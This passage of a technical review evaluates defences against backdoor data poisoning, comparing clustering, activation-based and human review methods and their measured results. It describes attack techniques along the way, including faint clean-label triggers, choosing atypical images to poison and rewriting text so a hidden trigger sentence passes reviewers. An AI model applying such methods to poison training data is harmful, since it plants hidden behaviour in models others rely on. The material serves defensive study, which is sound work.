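For MNIST, at least, either LABOR's clusters must have been more accurate than reported, or some unreported rule must have shortened the list. The two CIFAR-10 tests in the table also suggest that the clusters differed between tests. In the white-square test, LABOR deleted at least 4,753 clean images, or 9.6% of all clean images. If it had deleted clean images at the same rate in the WaNet test, about 4,320 of the 5,327 suspects would have been clean. About 4,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images would then have stayed in the training set, easily enough for a working backdoor,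 yet attack success fell to 10.13%. If LABOR instead caught all 5,000, it deleted only 327 clean images, or 0.7%, which would require clusters about as accurate as the best available today.

The researchers could have settled this question by reporting how many of the deleted items were poisoned. They planted the poison themselves, so counting it would have taken no extra experiment. Other work on filtering training data reports this. *IBD-PSC* (2024), for example, reports a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate close to zero for its filter, and attack success below 0.5% in CIFAR-10 models retrained on the filtered data.

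### An estimate of how much poison LABOR caught

The deletion counts allow an indirect estimate. In the white-square tests by Luo and colleagues, the number of suspects rose with the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5,253 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 5,761 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 6,538 |
| 7% | 3,500 | 7,246 |

Suppose LABOR flags a fixed share f of clean images and a fixed share d of poisoned images at all four poisoning rates. Going from 1% to 7% turns 3,000 clean images into poisoned ones, so the number of suspects should rise by 3,000 × (d − f). It rose by 1,993, so d − f is about 0.66. At the 1% rate there were 5,253 suspects, so 49,500f + 500d = 5,253. Solving the two equations gives f ≈ 9.8% and d ≈ 76%. Fitting a line through all four points gives d ≈ 77%.

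By this estimate, LABOR missed about a quarter of the poisoned images, whereas the miss formula gives 2%. The estimate is inferred from the counts, not measured or claimed by Luo and colleagues, and there is good reason to doubt it. If LABOR had missed that many, about 120 images with a white square would have survived at the 1% poisoning rate and about 830 at the 7% rate. Either number should be enough for a strong backdoor, but attack success fell to about 10% in both cases.

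The error rates probably weren't constant. If f fell from 9.6% to 8.2% as the poisoning rate rose, d could have been 98% throughout. Clusters can easily vary that much if the researchers trained a new clustering model for each test, and the counts do rise unevenly from one poisoning rate to the next, by 508, 777 and 708. The counts are compatible with the method catching nearly all the poisoned samples or missing a substantial share, and only the low attack success rates are evidence that it caught nearly all of them.

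### How much the clustering method mattered

Luo and colleagues also compared deletions and attack success on CIFAR-10 between MoCo (82.5% accurate) and k-means (75.6% accurate). The ranges in the table are their confidence intervals.

| | MoCo | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects, universal backdoor | 5,253 | 5,863 |
| Attack success afterwards, universal backdoor | 11.70% ± 0.76 | 12.89% ± 0.98 |
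| Suspects, partial backdoor | 4,675 | 5,079 |
| Attack success afterwards, partial backdoor | 12.24% ± 0.87 | 13.45% ± 1.01 |

They conclude that better clustering deletes fewer clean images and leaves a weaker backdoor. The formulas give the same direction, but the experiment provides little support. For each backdoor, attack success differs by 1.2 points and the intervals overlap. Combining the two intervals gives a margin of about 1.2 points for the universal backdoor and 1.3 for the partial one, so either difference could be due to chance.

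The size of the effects doesn't fit the formulas either. A drop of 6.9 points in accuracy should add about 3,400 false positives, but the universal test had only 610 more suspects. The same drop should add about four missed images, too few to change attack success noticeably.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of clustering accuracy, which can be far lower on look-alike classes and reach 99% on ordinary photographs. A simple test of the whole range would start with the true classes, move a chosen share of images to wrong clusters at random, and measure the resulting deletions and attack success. A second version could concentrate the errors on look-alike pairs.

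### Which clean items the curator loses

LABOR deleted about a tenth of CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that deleting 10% of a large collection of captioned images barely changed ordinary performance. Most datasets contain so many typical examples that a model can do without some of them, so average accuracy is a poor measure of the deleted images' value.

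However, the clean images that LABOR deletes are atypical. They are on the list because they look more like another class than their own. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 frogs were photographed from below and 40 of these are clustered with the birds. LABOR then deletes 80% of the frogs seen from below, but perhaps only 10% of all frogs. If the test set has ten such frogs among its 10,000 images and the new model gets four more of them wrong, clean accuracy drops by 0.04 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, although the model has become much worse at recognising frogs from below.

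Rare classes are at even greater risk. K-means with as many clusters as classes tends to split a large class rather than put a tiny one in its own cluster. A class with 50 examples among classes with thousands may never be the most common in any cluster, in which case no tag will match it. LABOR would then flag all 50 examples, even if their labels are correct. In data on network attacks or diseases, the rare class is often the most important one to recognise.

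Other methods for finding wrong labels have the same problem. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that most are more likely to flag examples from rare classes, which are often the most useful because they are scarce. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from the filtered dataset. According to *LEMoN* (2024), which presents a tool for finding wrong image captions, the false positives may include dialect phrases, under-represented languages and images of minority groups. A model trained on the filtered data could then work less well for the people concerned.

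Unequal class sizes also help the attacker. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) poisoned MNIST digits from rare classes and gave them the label of the most common class. With the same number of poisoned digits, attack success rose as the class sizes became more unequal. Filters also did worse. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, ASSET, the automated detector that Luo and colleagues suggest for clean-label attacks, caught 88% of the poisoned digits and flagged 38% of the clean ones. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, ASSET caught 33% and flagged 53%. A curator who runs ASSET alongside LABOR and deletes everything that either of them flags could lose more than half of the clean data.

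Deleting items suspected of being mislabelled doesn't always improve a model, even when there is no attack. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used several detectors to clean a dataset of 870,514 apps, used to train a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. No cleaned version produced a better model than the original data, partly because deleting the suspected apps also removed useful information.

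A curator can limit these losses by counting the flagged samples in each class before deleting anything. If LABOR flags 10% of most classes but 90% of one, that class probably has no cluster with its tag, and dividing the mixed clusters further may give it one. Rare types within a class are harder to protect because no label identifies them. *LEMoN* recommends that experts review the flagged items instead of letting a program delete them. At 82.5% accuracy, they would have to look at thousands of images.

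## Clusters taken from the poisoned classifier itself

LABOR clusters images without their labels so that false labels can't affect the clusters. An older method, Activation Clustering, uses the false labels to find the poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier on the suspect data, then clusters the images by how the classifier processes them. A person then judges whether a cluster is poisoned, rather than which class it shows.

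In the white-square attack, the classifier labels both a real airplane and a frog with a white square as "airplane", but it relies on features such as wings for the airplane and on the square for the frog. This difference shows up in the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for each image.

### How the method works

The curator trains a classifier on the whole suspect set, as in the first step of LABOR. A program then runs every training item through the classifier and records the activations of the last hidden layer.

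The program treats each class separately. The images labelled "airplane" include about 5,000 real airplanes and the 500 poisoned images. The program condenses each image's activations to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers don't measure similarity well. Then k-means splits the class into two clusters, ideally one with the real airplanes and one with the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues found that six or fourteen numbers per image worked about as well as ten.

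K-means splits every class in two, so ten classes produce 20 clusters. The attacker targeted only one class, so someone still has to decide which clusters are poisoned.

### Summaries for the reviewer

Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to show a person what an image cluster contains at a glance. One is a mosaic of small versions of all its images. When they repeated the road-sign attack from *BadNets*, the mosaic of the poisoned cluster, whose images were all labelled "speed limit", showed rows of stop signs with sticky notes on them.

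The other is an average of all the images in the cluster. Among the handwritten digits labelled "0", one cluster averaged to a 0 and the other to a 9, the digit the attacker had relabelled. An average also preserves anything that appears in the same place in every image, so it can make a fixed trigger easier to see.

For text, a program lists the words that best characterise each cluster's main topics, leaving out words common in the whole dataset. In a test on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. K-means split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The larger cluster's topic words included "bad", "dull" and "never", while the smaller one's included "good", "fun" and the signature.

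Either clue would make a reviewer suspicious, because the signature is an odd word to find in hundreds of reviews and praise does not belong in the negative class. Reading a few reviews confirms the suspicion, since one begins "Best indie of the year". The praise would reveal the poisoning even if the trigger were too subtle to notice.

### The results from 2018

On MNIST, the attacker inverted a few pixels in the corner of some digits and gave them the label of the next digit. When 10% of each class was poisoned, Activation Clustering sorted 99.97% of the digits correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels the same way was 58.6% accurate, well below the 90% accuracy of calling every digit clean.

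The method also sorted the road signs and film reviews perfectly. The road signs were an easier test, though, because at least 15% of the target class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not get the backdoor to work with 10% or less.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a class with several natural subgroups would split into those subgroups instead. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method was still 99.9% accurate. They think this is because the classifier has to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but has no reason to learn to tell a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label.

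### Letting a program judge the clusters

Chen and colleagues also offer three automatic tests for deciding whether a cluster is poisoned.

The most reliable test is to train a new classifier without the cluster and then use it to classify the cluster's items. A classifier trained without the white square should classify the poisoned frogs as frogs. The program divides the number of items that get their supplied label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below one suggests poison. However, each test requires training another classifier.

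A quicker test compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The score is close to one when items are much nearer to their own cluster than to the other, and close to zero when the clusters overlap.

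The table shows the ranges that Chen and colleagues found when they tested ten classes with and without poison.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |
| Share of items in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only reclassification leaves a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. Their cluster sizes nearly overlap, and would overlap if the attacker poisoned more of the class. Their silhouette scores do overlap, so no threshold on that score can sort all ten classes correctly.

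Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give another reason to distrust silhouette scores. They studied "natural backdoors", triggers that happen to work on models trained on clean data. Adding images with these triggers to clean images did not reliably raise the score, and many entirely clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. None of these models had learned from poisoned data, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary attacks, but it shows that a high score can occur without any poison.

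Reclassification can also miss a clean-label attack. The poisoned images labeled "airplane" really do show airplanes, so a new classifier would give them their supplied label and the cluster would pass.

### When the poison is a small or large share of a class

For Activation Clustering, what matters is the share of the target class that is poisoned, or its contamination. If the attacker relabels a share p of the dataset and the target class originally makes up a share q, the contamination is

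p / (p + q).

In CIFAR-10, q is 10%. A poisoning rate of 1% therefore gives a contamination of 9%, and a rate of 10% gives 50%.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) tested the method on MNIST with a small patch as the trigger. It used the size test, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images. The last column shows how well the method separates clean from poisoned images across all thresholds. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the method gets the two exactly backwards.

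| Contamination | Poisoned images caught | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.63 |
| 9.6% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 13.4% | 79% | 0.96 |
| 18.6% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 25.8% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.00 |

The failures at the top and bottom of the table have different causes. At low contamination, k-means does not isolate the poison, because it works poorly when one group is much larger than the other. Looking at the clusters would not help much, since the poisoned images are scattered among clean ones. This is a serious weakness, because the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time at 2.5% contamination, which is only about 150 poisoned images in a class of 6,000.

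At 35.9%, the clusters are nearly perfect, but the smaller one is too large for the size test to flag. At 55%, the poisoned images form the larger cluster, so the test flags the clean ones. A person looking at the mosaics would avoid both mistakes, at least with a dirty-label attack, because a cluster of 9s labelled "0" is wrong whatever its size.

Results at low contamination vary a lot between studies. At about 10% contamination, Chen and colleagues caught nearly all the poison on MNIST, while Guo and colleagues caught 40% of it. The studies used different triggers and networks, and a curator can't know in advance which result to expect.

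### Poison that does not form its own cluster

Poisoned samples can also blend in with clean ones because the source and target classes look alike. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) tested Activation Clustering on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a trigger that covered the whole image. In four of the pairs, it caught less than half of the poisoned images, which the paper attributes to similar activations in the two classes. LABOR also has difficulty with look-alike classes, although its clusters come from a different source.

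Attacks without a trigger are even harder to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that the method often depends on an explicit trigger to make the activations distinctive. FLIP changes only labels, so its poisoned images have no common feature that would put them in one cluster.

Despite these weaknesses, the method is still used. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), an open-source library, includes it and generates the mosaics. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) combines the method's suspects with those of another detector, and Han and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own in 2026.

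### A test on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested how well the method works without a person. The trigger was a white square, and the datasets were CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The program flagged the smaller cluster of a class only if it contained at most 35% of the class. This limit was meant to prevent false alarms in clean classes, which tend to split more evenly.

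Tamang trained five models for each dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives the average share of poisoned images that the program flagged.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Contamination of the target class | Poisoned images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 99.5% |

On the X-rays at 10%, the program flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run, with no false positives. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, it flagged no images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images.

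The 35% limit is the likely reason. If k-means separated the poison correctly, each cluster would have contained half of the class and the program would have flagged neither, but a reviewer with two mosaics would have seen the attack immediately. Tamang did not inspect the clusters, though, so k-means may have failed to separate the poison at all. Both mosaics would then have shown a mixture of airplanes and other things.

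An attacker can exploit a fixed limit, and doing so takes fewer poisoned images when there are more classes. Contamination exceeds 35% once there are more than about 54% as many poisoned images as clean images in the target class. That takes about 2,700 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, but only 270 in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class.

The program also raised false alarms on clean data. In two of the five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, about 3% of the dataset each time. It flagged none in the other three. The runs differed only in the random starting point of the training, and Tamang has no explanation for the different results. A reviewer could probably have dismissed these alarms after seeing that the images were correctly labelled and shared no mark.

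Tamang's main proposal was to combine the clusters with spectral signatures, a method that scores each item by how far it lies along the direction in which its class varies most. The combination ranked poisoned X-rays better than spectral signatures alone, but Tamang did not show that it was better than clustering alone. It didn't help with CIFAR-10 at 10%, where the spectral scores were also close to chance. The 35% limit can't explain those scores, because spectral signatures don't use it.

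### Replacing the person with a better test

Several later methods keep the idea of finding poisoned clusters but use other ways to form and judge them.

Guo and colleagues developed CCA-UD, which replaces k-means with an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. This lets it isolate small groups. To judge a cluster labelled "airplane", the program subtracts the average activations of airplanes known to be clean from the cluster's average. If the cluster is poisoned, the remainder should mostly represent the white square. The program adds this remainder to the activations of clean horses, ships and other images. If the classifier then classifies nearly all of them as airplanes, the program treats the cluster as poisoned.

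The test doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. In the MNIST experiment above, CCA-UD caught 91% of the poisoned images at 2.5% contamination and all of them at 55%, while flagging about 5% of the clean ones. It also caught 97% on average in a clean-label version of the attack. Unlike LABOR and Activation Clustering, CCA-UD requires the curator to have a small set of clean images from every class.

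*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for clean data by making an assumption about the attacker. The defence protects programs that detect malware or malicious network traffic. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless items, which are correctly labelled "benign", so that malicious items with the same trigger will later pass as benign.

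Their program clusters the benign items by a few important features, which can produce hundreds of clusters. It assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on that cluster and the malicious items. It then measures how well the model fits each remaining cluster, adds the best-fitting 5% of clusters to the training set, and trains again. It repeats this until the training set includes 80% of the clusters, then discards the rest. Poisoned clusters should be among those left out, because a model that has not learned the trigger fits them poorly.

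For one type of model that detects botnet traffic, attack success fell from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. For malware, it fell from 25–99% to 6–21%. However, the program also discards a lot of clean data. A more selective rule improved the botnet model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by up to 11 points, but attack success remained relatively high.

Automation makes particular sense here because a person can't judge hundreds of clusters of network measurements in seconds, as they can a mosaic of road signs. Severi and colleagues point out that verifying such data requires experts and is expensive.

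*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) presents a clustering method that does not use activations. It relies on the observation that learning to call frogs with white squares "airplane" does not help a model classify ordinary images, and vice versa. The method trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the items that the model fits best, and repeats this with a smaller and smaller selection. The result should be a group that is either all clean or all poisoned. The method sets this group aside and starts again with the remaining data.

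The program then trains a model on each group, and that model votes for every group in which it gets more than half of the labels right. The program keeps a group if the models that voted for it were trained on groups that together make up more than half of the data. This works only if most of the data is clean.

Jin and colleagues' defence reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 tests. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, compared with 93% for a model trained on clean data. In 24 tests with a small patch and one source class, the defence succeeded 22 times, while the best of three older defences, including Activation Clustering, succeeded five times. In a third of these tests, the attacker poisoned only 250 images, less than 5% of the target class, which is in the range where k-means often fails. The defence did worse when there was more poison, succeeding in 50 of 55 tests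 when 5% of the source class was poisoned but only 36 of 55 when 20% was.

### Which clusters a person should look at

Clusters made without labels and clusters of activations give a reviewer different evidence.

| | Clusters made without labels (LABOR) | Clusters of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters for ten classes | 10 | 20 |
| What the person has to recognise | The most common class | A wrong class or a repeated trigger |
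| Where dirty-label poison should be | Spread over its true classes | Together in one cluster of the target class |
| Clean-label attacks | Invisible | Sometimes visible, if the trigger is |
| Wrong labels without a trigger | Visible in principle | Probably invisible |
| Very little poison in the target class | No particular problem | Often missed |

Naming a cluster is usually easier than judging whether a cluster of activations is poisoned. Judging is just as easy when the cluster contains stop signs labelled as speed limits, but it is much harder in a clean-label attack, where both clusters contain real airplanes and the only difference may be a faint pattern.

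A curator learns much more about the attack from a poisoned cluster of activations than from LABOR. If 1% of the images are poisoned, someone who inspects 150 images for LABOR will see one or two poisoned ones on average, and may not notice anything odd about them. LABOR's list of suspects is no clearer, because most of the images on it are clean. A mosaic of 500 images with the same white square shows that there was an attack, what the trigger is and which label the attacker chose. A program can then search for the square in the rest of the data.

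A curator who uses LABOR can add Activation Clustering with little extra work, because the first step of LABOR already trains the classifier it needs. For CIFAR-10, the curator also has to look at 20 mosaics. Even if none of them looks suspicious, the curator can't rule out an attack, since a small amount of poison may be scattered through both clusters of its class.

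## What human reviewers see and what they miss

A reviewer who tags clusters only has to recognise what an image shows, and overlooking a trigger does no harm. A reviewer who checks a dataset item by item has to decide whether someone has tampered with each image. People are fairly good at this when the label is wrong and very bad at it when only the image has changed.

### A test with 48 professional annotators

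In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well professionals detect poisoned images. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. The poisoned images were in the same positions in every dataset so that the results would be comparable. They hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned each annotator to one dataset, with three annotators per dataset. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

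| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| Both image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the image | 5 | over 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison, so the annotators did little better than chance at spotting poison when the labels were correct.

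The first two rows are so close that the annotators probably caught poisoned samples by noticing the wrong label and got little help from the trigger. The first row comes from one attack and three annotators, so the small difference between the rows means little. To notice a wrong label, a person has to name the object and compare that name with the label, which takes nearly the same skill as tagging. The miss rates also lie between the naming error rates of careful reviewers (about 5%) and crowd workers (about 18%).

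The same error rate does much more harm in item-by-item review than in tagging clusters. A reviewer who misnames one image in ten will still tag most clusters correctly, because each image is only one of about 15 votes. In item-by-item review, every missed image stays in the training set. If annotators with these error rates checked all 50,000 images in the white-square example, they would miss about 54 of the 500 poisoned ones, and 50 were enough for a backdoor with a small patch. They would also flag about 4,500 clean images, ten for every poisoned one they caught.

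If three people checked each image and a flag from any one of them were enough, the miss rate would fall to about 0.1%, but 25% of the clean images would also be flagged. Both figures depend on the three people making independent mistakes. In practice they would probably misjudge the same blurry cats and dogs, so the miss rate would fall by less.

Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They did not test how well people do with larger images, in which some triggers might be easier to see.

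### Triggers designed to escape notice

Attackers have planned for human reviewers for years. Tsipras and colleagues developed their clean-label attack because reviewers would notice the wrong labels in an ordinary attack. They also made the trigger fainter by slightly brightening or darkening the corner pixels instead of turning them white or black. An attacker can put the faint pattern in the training images and use the full-strength one against the trained model, so reviewers of the training data never see the obvious version.

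A newer attack targets datasets that a curator has enlarged with AI-generated images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) insert the trigger by slightly shifting the numbers that represent a half-finished image. The remaining generation steps make the change harder to see. The attack success rate was 98.27% when they poisoned 20% of the target class in a small version of CIFAR-10, but only 39.91% on a dataset with 196 types of car.

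Twenty participants, briefed on what triggers usually look like, saw groups of five images and had to pick the poisoned one in each. They picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. They knew that exactly one image in each group was poisoned, so they could not err by judging all five clean. A curator would not know this and would find the task harder.

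There is less evidence on text. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) starts with sentences that mention the trigger, such as "James Bond", and clearly don't fit the target label. A program replaces one word at a time until the trigger is gone, while keeping the sentence fluent and preserving its effect on the model. Adding 50 of these sentences to about 67,000 from film reviews made a model classify 93.5% of negative test sentences that mentioned James Bond as positive.

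In a pilot, six doctoral students in machine learning searched a list of 100 sentences for poison. The one poisoned sentence was "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict." The students had read the paper and had unlimited time, but did not know whether the list contained any poison. Two of them found the sentence. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusions from this, because the group was small and poison was far more common in the list than it would be in a real attack.

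The students also didn't see the labels. The attack labels the sentence "positive" even though it is a complaint, so more students might have found it if they had seen the labels. LABOR might catch it too, if the clusters separate praise from criticism.

### Why tagging cannot reveal clean-label poison

Suppose an attacker adds a white square to 500 images of airplanes and leaves their labels alone. The clustering algorithm puts most of them with the other airplanes, the reviewer tags the cluster "airplane", and the classifier also predicts "airplane", so the program flags nothing. A reviewer who noticed the squares would still give the cluster the same tag, although they could report them separately.

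LABOR can delete clean-label poisoned images only by accident, when they land in the wrong cluster. This would happen to about 88 of the 500 at a clustering accuracy of 82.5%, but to only three or four at 99.3%. Better clustering therefore makes LABOR slightly worse at stopping clean-label attacks.

Accidental deletions may be more common with an attack that targets unusual images. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes. The attacker uses a pretrained network to measure each image's average distance to the 50 most similar images in the class, then poisons the images with the highest averages. Such images, like distorted ones, make the model rely more on the trigger. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, selecting images this way raised the success rate of a small patch trigger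 from 45% to 92%.

An airplane that looks unlike other airplanes is also more likely to be clustered with the birds, where LABOR would flag it. This could remove a good part of the poison, but that is only a guess, because Luo and colleagues did not test LABOR on any clean-label attack.

### Adding an automated detector

Luo and colleagues suggest running LABOR alongside the detector ASSET, arguing that the two complement each other. ASSET can defeat clean-label attacks but fails against variants of the partial backdoor, which LABOR can handle. An attack that is both clean-label and partial might escape both methods, but Luo and colleagues consider such attacks hard to carry out.

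The proposal gives up one of LABOR's main advantages, that it needs no trusted data. ASSET trains a network to fit a set of clean items well and the whole dataset badly, which makes the poisoned items stand out. Luo and colleagues list it among the methods that require a clean set. A curator who suspects a clean-label attack would have to assemble the clean set from data in which people can barely recognise the poison. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random 100 that have passed human inspection will include at least one poisoned image about 60% of the time.

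Even that much contamination can ruin a defence. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones cut the share of poison a detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. A method for repairing backdoored models reduced attack success to 12.58% with 1,000 clean images, but left it at 81.82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. The tests did not include ASSET, so it may be more robust.

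Zeng and colleagues responded by developing Meta-Sift, which selects a clean set automatically. It looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part fits the other badly, which should separate clean items from poisoned ones. They report that every image it selected was clean under a wide range of attacks. A curator could therefore use Meta-Sift to supply ASSET with clean data and then run LABOR as well, though this would be much more complicated than looking at 150 images.

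It is also unclear how well ASSET handles recent attacks. The tests in *ASSET* (2023) covered three clean-label attacks, including the one by Tsipras and colleagues. Narcissus, which uses an optimised noise pattern, needed the lowest poisoning rate of the three, at 0.05%, or 25 images in CIFAR-10. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the 25 images by their method instead of at random, the success rate of Narcissus rose from 56% to 90%. Xiang and colleagues tested their own attack against two defences, but not against ASSET.

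### A vote among 22 verified images

Han and colleagues use human judgement differently. In their method, SAGE, people verify 20 clean and two poisoned images, and a program compares the rest with these. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the clean images were two from each class, and all 22 came from the suspect dataset.

The program first needs features that reflect how similar images are. Han and colleagues trained a network to produce them using CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, by having it classify images according to which labelled examples they most resembled. Training took about 30 minutes, and the program can then check 50,000 images in four minutes.

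Let s_j be the similarity between an unverified image and verified image j, on a scale from −1 to 1. The image's poison score is

[the sum of exp(τ s_j) over the verified poisoned images] / [the sum of exp(τ s_j) over all verified images].

The program deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The constant τ controls how much more the most similar verified images count in the vote.

Suppose an airplane has a similarity of 0.9 to the two poisoned images, 0.7 to the two clean airplanes and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. With τ = 13, its score is 0.93 and the program deletes it. With τ = 3.5, the 18 dissimilar images have much more influence, so the score falls to 0.44 and the program keeps the airplane. Han and colleagues report both values of τ for what appear to be the same settings, so anyone reproducing the method should check which one applies.

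They ran each of the three triggerless attacks at three strengths, with 20 attempts at each strength and 500 poisoned images per attempt. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among these nine settings.

| Method | Poisoned images found | Images deleted | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 | 0–20% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 | 0–15% |
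| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 1,000 | 15–60% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of attempts. Between half and two thirds of the images SAGE deleted were poisoned. The formulas give about 5% for LABOR at the same poisoning rate.

SAGE's advantage over the other defenses is smaller in attack success than in poison found. Each attack success rate comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 5 percentage points, and SAGE and EPIC are at most a few attempts apart. In one setting, Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images on average, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. The comparison also puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage, because Zeng and colleagues designed it to pick out clean images, while Han and colleagues used it in reverse and deleted the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

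Deep k-NN is the closest of these methods to LABOR, because it flags an image whose label disagrees with the labels of most similar images. Deep k-NN missed more than half of the poison in every setting, as expected when the poisoned images are correctly labeled.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced successful attacks from six in 20 attempts (30%) to two in 20 (10%).

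The next table shows how often four clean-label backdoor attacks succeed after cleansing, each with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The three "Wicked" attacks use Nguyen and colleagues' method of selecting unusual images to poison, and differ only in the trigger.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
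| Wicked, small patch | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked, blended image | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked, wave pattern | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |

The Wicked attacks succeed least often against FLARE, but FLARE deleted so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. With SAGE, clean accuracy stayed at 93% or above. Still, an attacker who can try more than once can use a backdoor that works on 27% to 46% of inputs.

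Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and Confusion Training all did at least as well as SAGE on Narcissus and much worse on the Wicked attacks. A detector's success against Narcissus is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when the attacker chooses the images more cleverly. Han and colleagues did not test ASSET, but this is a good reason to doubt that its older results would carry over to such attacks.

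### Why the clean examples should cover every class

Han and colleagues also compared clean examples spread evenly over the classes with clean examples drawn at random. With an even spread, two verified poisoned images were enough to find most of the others. With random examples, it took about five. The random examples also led SAGE to delete 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 for the even spread. (The second range is hard to reconcile with their main results, which imply about 350 to 500 for the same attacks.)

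The formula shows why covering every class matters more than the number of examples. If none of the verified clean images is a ship, an ordinary ship has no similar clean image to count in its favor, and it may resemble the poisoned images more than it resembles any of the clean ones. Twenty random images from ten equally common classes leave out at least one class 79% of the time. In a clean-label attack, the supplied labels are correct, so the curator can avoid this problem by using them to pick images from every class.

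### Where the first two poisoned images would come from

In these experiments nobody had to find the first two poisoned images, because the researchers made the poison themselves. The figure of 473 random draws to find two at a poisoning rate of 1% assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned image they see. If they recognise only 14%, as the annotators did in the study by Zeng and colleagues, they need about 3,400 draws. They would flag about 300 clean images along with about five poisoned ones, and an expert would have to tell them apart.

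Han and colleagues argue that verification requires examining each image slowly and deliberately. This is reasonable, but they did not test whether an expert who takes more time can recognise the poison. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, briefed participants could not recognise it, even with four clean images for comparison.

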